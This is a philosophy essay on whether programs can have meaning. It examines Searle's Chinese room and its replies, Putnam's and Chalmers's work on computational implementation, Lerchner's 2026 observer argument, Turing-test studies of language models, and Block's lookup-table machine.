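Most people know what hamburgers are because they have seen or eaten some. Schank's computer had done neither, so perhaps its symbols lacked meaning because it was isolated from the world. Suppose engineers put a computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, and the robot can find a hamburger and pick it up. Defenders of the robot reply hold that the symbols in such a computer could mean something because they are connected to the world.

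Searle first observes that the robot reply is inconsistent with strong AI, because it makes understanding depend on more than a program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. He just has more symbols, and he understands them no better than before.

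In a 1980 commentary described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have them. He argued that a man sitting in a robot's head is the wrong kind of connection, but that this doesn't show every connection would be wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which connections were right.

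Tim Crane suggested in 1991 that a man who had memorised the rules and then lived among Chinese people would soon work out what the symbols meant. No doubt he would, but he would use his own eyes and intelligence to do so. Crane's example supports the claim that contact with the world matters, but it does not show whether such contact would also enable a computer to learn what the symbols mean.

Searle's answer shows that the camera would not tell the *man* what the symbols mean. But if content comes from causal connections with the world, no part of the system needs to know about those connections. The cells in Ava's optic nerve do not know that they are connected to her eyes. Searle's answer therefore persuades only those who, like him, already reject such theories of content. Whitmer, in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, explains Searle's reason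 for rejecting them with the example of hallucination. Someone who hallucinates a tree can be in the same mental state as someone who sees one, although no tree causes the hallucination. Searle infers that content, in at least one sense of the word, depends on the operation of the brain and not on the impact of the outside world. The question of how symbols connect with what they stand for later became known as the symbol grounding problem.

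### The brain simulator and the water pipes

Schank's program did not work much like a brain. Suppose instead that a program copied every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she read a story and answered questions about it. If the computer didn't understand the story, it is hard to see why she would.

Searle thinks simulating a Chinese speaker's brain is an odd proposal for supporters of strong AI to make, since they had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. In his reply, another thought experiment, the man in the room operates a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. He follows a rulebook to open and close the valves, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the simulation copies the formal pattern of neuron firings but leaves out what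 matters, the brain's power to produce mental states.

This case is weaker than the original one. In the room, Searle could tell from his own point of view that he did not understand Chinese. Here he only works the valves, and the conclusion rests on the feeling that plumbing cannot understand anything. Leibniz appealed to a similar feeling in the *Monadology* when he imagined a thinking machine as large as a mill, and said that a visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would not find any thoughts either, so failing to see understanding among the pipes is poor evidence that there is none. Searle adds that the man could imagine the whole network in his head, but that only raises the same dispute as the memorised rulebook.

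The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged Searle with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. She goes on talking just as before, but on Pylyshyn's reading of Searle, her words would at some point stop meaning anything to her.

Whitmer, who defends Searle, thinks Searle could accept that Ava keeps her mind. The chips would have real electrical effects on one another and on her remaining neurons, whereas a program that describes those effects does not produce them. Searle himself wrote that experiments would have to determine whether silicon could do the job in a damaged brain. This position is consistent, but it means Searle's argument does not rule out a mind made entirely of chips.

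Searle also considers a combination of all these proposals, a robot that behaves exactly like a person and has a computer in its head that simulates a whole brain. He concedes that it would be rational, even irresistible, to believe that such a robot had a mind. But he thinks we should give up that belief if we learn that a formal program explains everything the robot does.

### Whether the argument rests on intuition

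Block wrote in 1980 that Searle's argument "depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think". He thought that we should sometimes give up such intuitions, and that we might have to change our concept of understanding to fit what we learn about machines. Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for Searle's thought experiment.

The charge that the argument relies on intuition is unfair to Searle's claim that the man does not understand Chinese, since the man cannot translate the stories or say in English what they are about. The philosopher Larry Hauser suggests that the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it, but if so, this understanding has no effect on anything else he thinks or does. Searle's claims about the whole room and the pipes rely more on intuition.

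Churchland and Churchland, who agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, attack axiom 3 by constructing a parallel argument:

- Electricity and magnetism are forces.
- The essential property of light is luminance.
- Forces are not the same thing as luminance, and are not enough for it.
- So electricity and magnetism are not the same thing as light, and are not enough for it.

Churchland and Churchland compare Searle's argument to an objection that a critic might have raised soon after 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic describes a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory, the magnet produces electromagnetic waves, so there ought to be light, yet the room is pitch black. The waves are there, but their frequency is too low to be visible, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Churchland and Churchland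 conclude that the darkness of the "luminous room" shows nothing about the nature of light. Likewise, they argue, whether symbol manipulation could produce content is a question for research, which Searle cannot settle by describing a room that seems to contain no understanding.

Searle replies that light and formal symbols are not alike. Physicists explain light by the causal powers of electromagnetic waves, but formal symbols have no causal powers except to produce the next step of the program when a machine is running, and no research will uncover hidden powers in 0s and 1s. A computer has physical powers, such as giving off heat, but supporters of strong AI cannot appeal to those because they hold that the hardware makes no difference.

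This leaves out a third possibility, that what matters is the causal organisation a program gives its hardware, which many kinds of hardware could share. David Chalmers makes the point with a parody in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The argument fails because carrying out a recipe involves more than its text. Searle could answer that a cook who followed the same steps with sand would not get a cake. The parody shows that a running program is more than syntax, but not that its organisation would produce a mind in any material.

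Several critics argue that the room seems not to understand because it is slow. Dennett argues that speed is essential to intelligence, since an animal that worked things out too slowly would not survive. Maudlin disagrees, and the encyclopedia adds that meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. That seems right. Slowness may explain how the room appears to us, but it does not settle whether the room understands.

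Churchland and Churchland also thought that the argument did not apply to neural networks, which do not work by following rules for symbols. Searle replied with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of one unit in a network, though none of them understands Chinese. He added that a single man in a room could work through, one step at a time, any computation that a network does in parallel. If so, the argument also applies to language models, because a person could in principle do their arithmetic by hand.

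Churchland and Churchland reply that no neuron in a brain understands English, although the whole brain does. They add that a fair simulation of a brain, with a person for every neuron and a child to run along every connection, would take the populations of more than 10,000 earths, and they see no reason to be sure that such a system could not think. Copeland (1993), in *The curious case of the Chinese gym*, likewise calls Searle's extension of the argument to networks fallacious. The gym shows that switching from rules to networks is not enough to escape the argument, but it has the same weakness as the original, since it infers that the whole does not understand from the fact that the people in it do not.

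### The causal powers of the brain

Searle denies that anything could think *solely* because it ran the right program. He accepts that machines can think, obviously so, because human beings are biological machines. He also accepts that an artefact could think if its makers duplicated whatever causes thought in brains. He even grants that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that brains think and can be described as computers.

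Searle's positive view adds a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds. He concludes that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains. He compares this to saying that an electric engine must be as powerful as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. The comparison leaves open how the engine has to work. Searle thinks biology matters because the mental phenomena we understand best have very specific causes. Some kinds of thirst, for example, come from neurons firing in the hypothalamus in response to the peptide angiotensin II. He says that simulating this process does not duplicate it.

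On this view, it is an empirical question which materials could produce a mind, just as it is whether photosynthesis could use something other than chlorophyll. Martians might have minds with a different chemistry, and in 1990 Searle said that, for all we know, thinking machines could be made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. In 1980, however, he called stones, toilet paper and water pipes the wrong kind of stuff. It is hard to see how he could know this in advance if the question is empirical.

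Churchland and Churchland ask which causal powers Searle means. A thinking machine would hardly need every power a brain has, such as the power to smell bad when it rots. Searle must mean the powers relevant to having a mind, and nobody yet knows which those are. The Churchlands mention artificial retinas and cochleas built by Carver Mead's group, whose circuits respond to real light and sound much as a cat's retina and a barn owl's cochlea do, without any neurochemicals. They claim only that some of what nervous tissue does is possible without its chemistry, not that the artificial retinas see anything.

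Whitmer tries to make the idea more definite by proposing that an artificial brain would have the same intentional states as a human one only if its parts interacted electrically in an analogous way. This goes beyond anything Searle said, and Whitmer does not show that the electrical interactions matter, rather than the chemistry or the pattern of organisation.

The requirement of equal causal powers does not by itself count against programs. Anything that causes minds must have the power to cause minds, and running a program might provide that power. Searle rules this out by appealing to the broad argument, so his talk of causal powers gives no independent reason to reject strong AI. He also gives no test for whether a machine has these powers. If engineers built a device that had them, he would not object to calling it artificial intelligence, but he would say that the engineers had abandoned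 strong AI.

### What the critics accept and what they deny

Most of Searle's critics accept that the man in the room does not understand Chinese. If they are right, someone can follow a program perfectly and give excellent answers without understanding what the symbols mean. This rules out the simplest version of strong AI, in which anything that carries out the right program thereby understands. Anyone who credits a computer with original content therefore has to explain what in the system has it, and why.

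Beyond this, the critics disagree. Some defend the systems reply and argue that the man is the wrong thing to examine, since he is only part of what runs the program. Even if he memorises the rulebook, they deny that every system inside him shares his ignorance. Others defend the virtual mind reply and reject the first premise of the narrow argument. They say strong AI requires only that running the program *creates* something that understands, which need not be the thing that runs it.

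Those who favour the robot reply can accept both of Searle's conclusions about programs on their own. They deny only that these conclusions apply to a computer with the right connections to the world. Churchland and Churchland deny that Searle knows axiom 3 to be true, though they too expect little from machines that manipulate symbols by rules, because such machines perform badly at much of what brains do well. Chalmers can grant axiom 3 for symbols considered in the abstract, but denies that a running program is only syntax. A few critics reject axiom 2 and say the brain has no semantics either, in which case people have no more original content than the room does.

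## When a simulation is the real thing

### Rainstorms and sums

In 1980, Searle asked why anyone would expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything, when a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet and a simulated fire burns nothing down. Simulating a process means modeling it, as a forecaster's computer models tomorrow's rain, while instantiating it, which Searle calls "duplication", means being a real case of it. On his view, a program that models Ava's belief that it is raining is not itself a case of that belief.

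Supporters of strong AI often reply with an example from arithmetic. If a laptop simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25, the laptop really adds the numbers and gets 42. Likewise, a program that models a chess player can win a real game.

The two examples differ in what it takes to be the thing in question. Rain is water, and the computer reproduces the pattern of a storm without the water. Adding is getting from two numerals to the right third one by a reliable method, and a model that reproduces this pattern does exactly that. This suggests a criterion:

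*A simulation of something is a real case of it when being that thing consists in having the organisation that the simulation preserves.*

Chalmers (2012) gives a more precise version in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. He calls the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts its *causal topology*. A property is an *organisational invariant* if no change that preserves this pattern can remove the property. Flying is not one, because someone could move an aeroplane to the ground while its parts went on interacting as before. Digestion is not one either, because if surgeons gradually replaced a stomach with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, no food would break down. Chalmers claims that most mental properties are organisational invariants, and that a simulation that preserves a mind's causal topology would therefore be a mind. A program that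 gave the same answers as Ava by quite different means would not qualify.

Comparisons with simulated storms and simulated addition don't settle whether intentionality is an organisational invariant. The storm comparison works only if aboutness is like wetness, and the addition comparison works only if aboutness is like adding. Searle can accept that simulated adding is adding, since a system can produce the right numeral without thinking about a number. He says that his desk adding machine can calculate but has no intentionality, and that a computer that prints "4" doesn't know that "4" means 4.

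Searle argues that minds don't necessarily belong with arithmetic just because brains process information and rainstorms do not. If "information" means something that has content for the system, then whether computers process any is the question in dispute. If it means only that one pattern goes in and another comes out, then typewriters and hurricanes process information too, so processing information in this sense doesn't show that computers resemble brains.

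Chalmers has a better reason for classing belief with arithmetic. Following the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, he holds that a state is a belief because of its causal role. Ava's belief about the rain, for example, leads her to fetch an umbrella. A system with the same causal topology would have a state that played the same role. Searle objects that a state is the belief that it is raining because of its content, not its form. Chalmers can agree that content matters, since he thinks that brains get their content from their causal organisation and causal relations. Searle denies that any such organisation would be enough, so they disagree about where content comes from.

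Chalmers also makes an exception for mental states that depend partly on the world outside the head. Whether Ava knows that it is raining depends on the weather, and on some views what she believes depends on her surroundings too. A copy of her internal organisation could not reproduce these outside conditions, so Chalmers claims only that it would contribute as much to such states as her brain does. Even if he is right, a simulated brain with no connection to the world might lack some of the content of Ava's thoughts.

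The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad rejects even this limited claim in *The causal topography of cognition* (2012), arguing that computers can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. But Harnad treats feeling as essential to cognition, so his position gives no separate reason to deny that a system without feelings could have states with content.

### From a program to a machine that runs it

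Chalmers's position requires a fact about which organisation a machine has, and the program alone does not provide one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett points out that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add. A program must be run to produce a result, just as the recipe in Chalmers's parody must be carried out. In a running computer, voltages and circuits causally affect one another much as neurons do.

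On Chalmers's definition, a machine implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. For example, a lamp with a push button can be described as a computation with two states, OFF and ON, where a press switches it from one to the other. Countless arrangements of electrons in the lamp count as OFF, and the lamp implements this computation only if a press in any of them leads to some arrangement that counts as ON.

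More generally, a computation has rules of the form (S, I) → S′, meaning that state S with input I leads to state S′. A machine implements it if there is a mapping *f* from the machine's physical states and inputs to the formal ones such that, for every rule:

if the machine is in a state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this reliably causes it to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′.

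A full definition also covers outputs, in the same way.

### The rock and the wall

Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that such mappings are far too easy to find. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the argument and then criticises it.

Consider a computation with no inputs and just two rules, A → B and B → A. If it starts in A, it runs ABAB. Now watch a rock for four minutes from noon. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps altering it slightly. Call the range of states it passes through in the first minute s₁, in the second minute s₂, and so on. Then group them:

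| Minute from noon | Physical state | Group | Formal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | s₁ | a = "s₁ or s₃" | A |
| Second | s₂ | b = "s₂ or s₄" | B |
| Third | s₃ | a | A |
| Fourth | s₄ | b | B |

Under this mapping, the rock has run ABAB. Other groupings give other sequences. For example, if s₁ and s₂ count as A, and s₃ and s₄ count as B, the rock has run AABB.

Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical object implements every *finite-state automaton*, a computation with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. If running the right automaton were enough to have beliefs, a rock would have them. Putnam took this as a reason to give up explaining the mind as a computation.

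In his 1990 version of the argument, Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. In The New York Review of Books, he described the argument as an extension of the Chinese room, which was supposed to show that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax. He now added that syntax is not intrinsic to physics.

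The philosopher John Preston distinguishes the claim about the wall from an argument Searle considered more fundamental. A stricter definition of computation might exclude walls, but Searle thought this would not help, because syntax is *observer-relative*. On this view, a voltage is a 1 only if somebody treats it as a 1. But Ava's thought is about the rain whether or not anyone interprets her. If computation exists only relative to an observer, it cannot give her thought its content.

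### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what actually happened. The rule A → B requires that if the rock *were* in a state that counts as A, however it got there, it would go on to a state that counts as B. Chalmers does not rely on the complaint that "s₁ or s₃" is not a natural state of a rock, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out mappings like Putnam's.

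The rock fails this test in two ways. First, if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock would have been slightly cooler and might have entered a state outside s₂, which the mapping does not count as B. So the step from A to B was not reliable. Second, suppose the computation also has the rules C → D and D → C, which were never used because it started in A. Nothing in the rock corresponds to C. The rock matches only one run of the computation, just as a film of a chess game matches only that game.

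Searle's wall has the same problem. If someone running WordStar had typed a different letter, a different letter would have appeared in the document. We have no reason to think the wall's molecules would have responded correctly to anything that might have counted as typing.

Chalmers himself shows that this reply needs strengthening. An object implements every automaton that has no inputs if it contains a *clock*, which goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, which stays in whichever position it is put. In the rock, radioactive decay might serve as the clock and a scratch as the dial. The clock makes each step reliable, and other positions of the dial provide runs that start in states such as C. Chalmers accepts this result and concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. A wind-up toy could go through the same series of states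 as a person, but it could not respond if something different happened.

Adding inputs does not quite solve the problem. Suppose one machine answers 0 to every number, and another works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. With a dial and a complete record of its inputs added, the first machine satisfies the definition for implementing the second. The mapping can use the record to assign the right formal state at every step, although no part of the machine tests a number for primality. If satisfying the definition were enough for implementation, an object with the right behaviour and a good enough record would implement whatever automaton explains that behaviour in people.

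Chalmers therefore requires the machine to have the right parts. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, an overall state is a list [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each item corresponds to a separate region of the machine, and the rules specify how each item depends on the others and on the input. With 1,000 items that can each take ten values, there are N = 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and the machine would have to make the correct transition from every one of them. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would meet these conditions at less than one in Nᴺ, so a rock would not meet them.

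An object could still meet Chalmers's definition without really performing the computation if every part recorded the earlier states of all the others, but with three parts, each record would become about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer in 100 steps. Chalmers thinks a better definition would exclude such an object, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, but he does not work out how. His definition may also wrongly exclude ordinary computers, because they move data around in memory, so an item on the list may have no fixed region of its own.

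The philosopher Oron Shagrir raises a different worry, that definitions like this one allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once. If implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, one system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts that this could happen, for example in a powerful computer running two AI programs. This result is strange, but much less damaging than the conclusion that a rock has every possible mind.

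Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker form of Putnam's result. He argues that over a finite period, every open system implements the *trace* of a program's run, the series of states the program actually goes through. This matters only if a mind could consist in a trace. Tim Maudlin raised a similar question about consciousness in 1989. It seems odd that blocking a connection that is not in use could change what someone is experiencing at that moment.

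For belief, it is much less odd that unused connections should matter. Part of believing that it is raining is being ready to take an umbrella when going out, and to reconsider on seeing a sprinkler. Ava has this readiness even on a day when she stays indoors and never looks out, while a film of her day lacks it. So Chalmers's appeal to what would have happened is more secure for states like belief than for experience.

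### Whether syntax depends on an observer

These conditions answer the claim about the wall, but Searle would say they do not answer his claim about syntax. He argues that syntax must be observer-relative because physics does not define syntactic properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Georges Rey objects that this does not follow, since physics does not define kidneys either, and kidneys do not depend on observers. John Haugeland argues that the symbols in a computer must be things that a process can systematically write and read back, so a pattern that someone happens to find in a wall is not a set of symbols.

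A milder kind of relativity is harmless. One laptop can run a clock and a text editor at once, and which of them people mention depends on what they want to know, but both descriptions are true. *Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) goes further and argues that implementation need not be trivial even if every physical system implements every computation, provided the context supplies a particular way of regarding the system. That might be enough for the sciences that use computational models. It would not satisfy someone who wants computation to explain original intentionality, because regarding a system in a certain way is already an intentional act.

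### Lerchner's argument

A new version of the argument from observers appeared in March 2026. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation cannot produce consciousness because computation exists only for someone who is already conscious. Alexander Lerchner is a researcher at Google DeepMind, although he states that his findings do not reflect his employer's views, as PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

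1. A machine implements a computation when a mapping *f* links its physical states to abstract ones. As the machine goes from p to p′, the computation goes from A = f(p) to A′ = f(p′).
2. The abstract states are concepts, such as "red". An organism forms a concept by extracting what many of its experiences have in common. An algorithm that sorts data into clusters finds only a dense region in a space of numbers.
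3. Physics does not sort a machine's states into symbols. A transistor may settle at 5 volts, but treating a whole range of voltages as the single symbol "1" is a further step, which Lerchner calls *alphabetisation*. Only an experiencing agent, the *mapmaker*, can take it.
4. Physics also leaves open which computation is going on. The same series of voltages could stand for a melody, the melody backwards or a stream of share prices.
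5. What a symbol means has no effect on the machine. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts.
6. The correct order is therefore physics, consciousness, concepts, computation. Computation presupposes consciousness and so cannot produce it.

Lerchner concludes that a computer can simulate consciousness but never instantiate it, just as a graphics chip that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution, not its program.

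He also discusses mechanical hearts, which pump blood but do not release hormones as real hearts do. In his view, the device reproduces one function that people have picked out, not the whole organ. But a mechanical heart really does pump. If aboutness is like pumping, a machine could have it while lacking much else that goes on in a brain.

### Which steps apply to aboutness

The claim that concepts come from experience applies to aboutness only if a system must have experienced red to have states about red things. Some philosophers believe this, but it needs a separate argument. Lerchner includes experience in his definition of a concept, so a system without experience has no concepts by that definition. The definition does not rule out such a system having states that are about red things in some other way.

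The claim that meaning has no effect on a machine does carry over, but it applies equally to brains. Ava's neurons fire because charged particles cross their membranes, not because of what the firing represents. Lerchner answers that Ava's concepts are physical states of her body and so have physical effects. Someone who thinks a computer's states have content can give the same answer, since those states are physical too.

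The melody example carries over best. If one structure fits both a tune and a series of share prices, structure alone does not determine what the states are about. This is a problem for the view that a program fixes the content of its states by itself, but not for the view that content also depends on connections with the world. A device that takes input from a microphone has different connections from one that takes input from a stock exchange, even if their voltages match for an hour.

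Lerchner comes close to granting this when he discusses robots. He agrees that sensors and limbs solve what he calls the "referential aspect" of the symbol grounding problem, because they connect the robot's symbols to a stream of data from outside. He denies that this would give the robot any experience, and observes that a weather model does not become the atmosphere when someone connects it to live sensors. He may be right about experience, but a belief about the weather only has to be about the weather, not become it.

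He could reply that the robot's reference is still derived, because engineers calibrated the converter that turns its sensor voltages into numbers. But a connection's origin does not obviously decide whether the reference is derived. If a surgeon gave Ava an artificial cochlea, engineers would have calibrated it, but her belief that she could hear rain would still be her own. Ava already had a mind before the operation, so the example shows only that calibration by engineers does not by itself make content derived.

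### Whether computation needs a mapmaker

The rest of Lerchner's argument depends on the claim that computation requires a mapmaker. If that were true, a machine's computational states could not exist without somebody else's mind, which would matter for aboutness as much as for consciousness.

Chalmers's definition of implementation requires only that a suitable mapping exist, not that anyone have it in mind. Similarly, the fingers of Ava's left hand would map one-to-one onto those of her right even if nobody had ever counted them. The abstract states don't have to be concepts, either. Chalmers points out that a machine could implement a computation whose rules were written at random and whose states had no sensible interpretation. The lamp's OFF and ON are better examples of abstract states than Lerchner's "Pain" and "Red", which make it easy to think that a computation comes with a meaning.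 OFF and ON only label the ways the lamp responds to a press.

Alphabetisation is the harder case, since somebody seems to decide that 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts are the same symbol. But in a working chip, the next circuit responds to both voltages in the same way. Engineers choose the design and the label "1", but once they have built the chip, it is a fact about the chip that the two voltages produce the same response. Relabelling also has limited power. If a calculator breaks and gives 43 for 17 + 25, its owner cannot repair it by reinterpreting its voltages. She could invent a code in which 43 stood for 42, but the code would also have to work for every other sum she might enter.

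*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper in defence of Lerchner, grants that causal constraints narrow the range of possible computational descriptions but denies that they make computation independent of observers. It holds that computation does not happen in nature, and that agents with the right concepts describe nature in computational terms. Describing a machine as computing does require the concept of computation, just as describing a stomach as digesting requires the concept of digestion. But stomachs were digesting long before anyone had that concept. To show that computation is different, a defender of Lerchner would have to find something in a computation that is missing when the causal pattern occurs without an observer. The obvious candidate is the meaning of the symbols, and Chalmers's definition does not include meaning.

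If sorting the world into categories always needed an interpreter, the interpreter's own categories would need another, and so on without end. In his account of the mapmaker, Lerchner avoids this regress by saying that an organism does not choose its categories. Its metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states, without an interpreter inside to read them. That is a sensible answer, but it means that a physical process can do the sorting without an interpreter, so Lerchner must explain why a metabolism can do this and a circuit cannot. He can say that the organism has experiences and the circuit does not, but that is a claim about which physical systems are conscious, and his argument about computation was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

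## Whether imitating the behaviour is enough

Ava's husband can usually tell what she believes about the weather from what she says and does, and he has never looked inside her head. If a machine talked and acted just as she does, he would seem to have the same grounds for thinking that it had beliefs. People who find this convincing may have either of two claims in mind:

1. The right behaviour is good *evidence* that a system has states with content.
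2. The right behaviour, or the capacity for it, is *all there is* to having such states.

Whether imitating a believer's behaviour is enough for belief depends on whether behaviour is only evidence of belief or is what belief consists in. If it is only evidence, a perfect imitation of a believer might believe nothing, just as a person can have a high temperature without an infection. But if believing consists in behaving in certain ways, as winning a football match consists in scoring more goals than the other side, then anything that imitates a believer perfectly has beliefs.

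### Turing's game and other minds

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" He thought that answering it from the ordinary use of the words would amount to something like an opinion poll, which he called absurd, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that his criterion was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often with the machine as with the man. The more famous figures, a five-minute conversation and a 70% chance of a correct identification, come from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

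The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. In practice, people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, and the machine answering that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep giving such answers.

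In 1980 Searle responded to the same argument, which he called the *other minds reply* to the Chinese room. It holds that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so if a computer behaves as they do, we should credit it with understanding too. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them. He thought a computer could produce all the same behaviour without having what we attribute to people.

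This is a fair answer to the claim that understanding is nothing more than behaviour, but behaviour could still be evidence of understanding. A better reason to treat people and machines differently is that Ava's husband knows more about her than how she behaves. He knows that she has a brain like his and that she learned the word "rain" partly by getting wet. He also knows that a language model may talk fluently about rain just because developers trained it on what people had written about rain. The model may still understand rain, but its fluency is weaker evidence that it does, like the marks of a pupil who has seen the exam paper in advance.

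### Language models in the Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report experiments whose first results they released in 2025. In each game, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Interrogators who could not tell the difference would choose the AI system half the time. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, took turns as interrogators and as the humans being judged. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

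Some of the models received background information and a minimal instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that looks for keywords and returns stock replies. If a user types "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA might ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. In a later replication, each of the 396 games lasted 15 minutes.

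| System | Instructions | Length | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 min | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 min | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 5 min | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 5 min | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its own script | 5 min | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 5 min | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 min | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 min | 56% |
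| ELIZA | Its own script | 15 min | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the real people it competed against. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators were not just guessing.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has less training text and a colloquial form unlike its written one. They let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for playing a human. Of the judges' 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed. The sample is small enough that judges might be somewhat better than chance. When they went by style, such as slang or a missing comma, they were wrong more often than right.

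Speech has been harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged spoken systems, including GPT-4o, to be human at most 38% of the time. They judged human speakers to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. A system could fail such a test because of its voice, even if it understood the conversation well.

The typed tests are not a good measure of understanding either. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games that Jones and Bergen analysed, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. The effect of the persona supports him, because a few lines of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing any of the numbers in its network. The instructions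 probably didn't double its understanding of what people said to it.

### Block's machine

A defender of Turing could blame these problems on the judges and ask for a better test. Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no test of behaviour could define intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. He considered the proposal that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say. He spoke of a capacity because a paralysed person can be intelligent without being able to show it.

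It is harder to find counterexamples to this proposal than to a similar account of pain. An actor can pretend perfectly to be in pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

Block described a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Programmers first list every conversation that two parties could type in that time in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the answers consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores this list. When an interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, it looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on. The machine always has a sensible answer, yet Block says it "has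 the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began.

Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Anyone who learned how he did it would stop treating his play as a sign of talent. But Block would still call Martians intelligent if they wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, even if they turned out to process information differently from us. He claims only that at least one way of producing the right answers, looking them up, does not count as intelligence.

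The machine would have to be absurdly large. Suppose that an interrogator can choose among only 1,000 sentences at each turn, and that the conversation lasts 20 turns. The number of different conversations to prepare for is

1,000²⁰ = (10³)²⁰ = 10⁶⁰

The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so storing 10⁶⁰ conversations at one per atom would take ten billion Earths. A tree that stored shared openings only once would save some space but still have 10⁶⁰ tips. Block's own figures, 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences an hour, give a much larger total of (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

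Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. That seems right, and if so, having thoughts takes more than the capacity to behave sensibly. But behaviour can still be evidence of thought. The number of possible conversations is so large that nothing in the universe could answer well in long, unrestricted ones by looking everything up, so a system that does answer well must be working out its answers in some other way. Newell and Simon thought that the task of intelligence was to avoid such explosions of possibilities. Block points out that adding this to the definition of intelligence would concede his point, since it is a condition on what happens inside the system.

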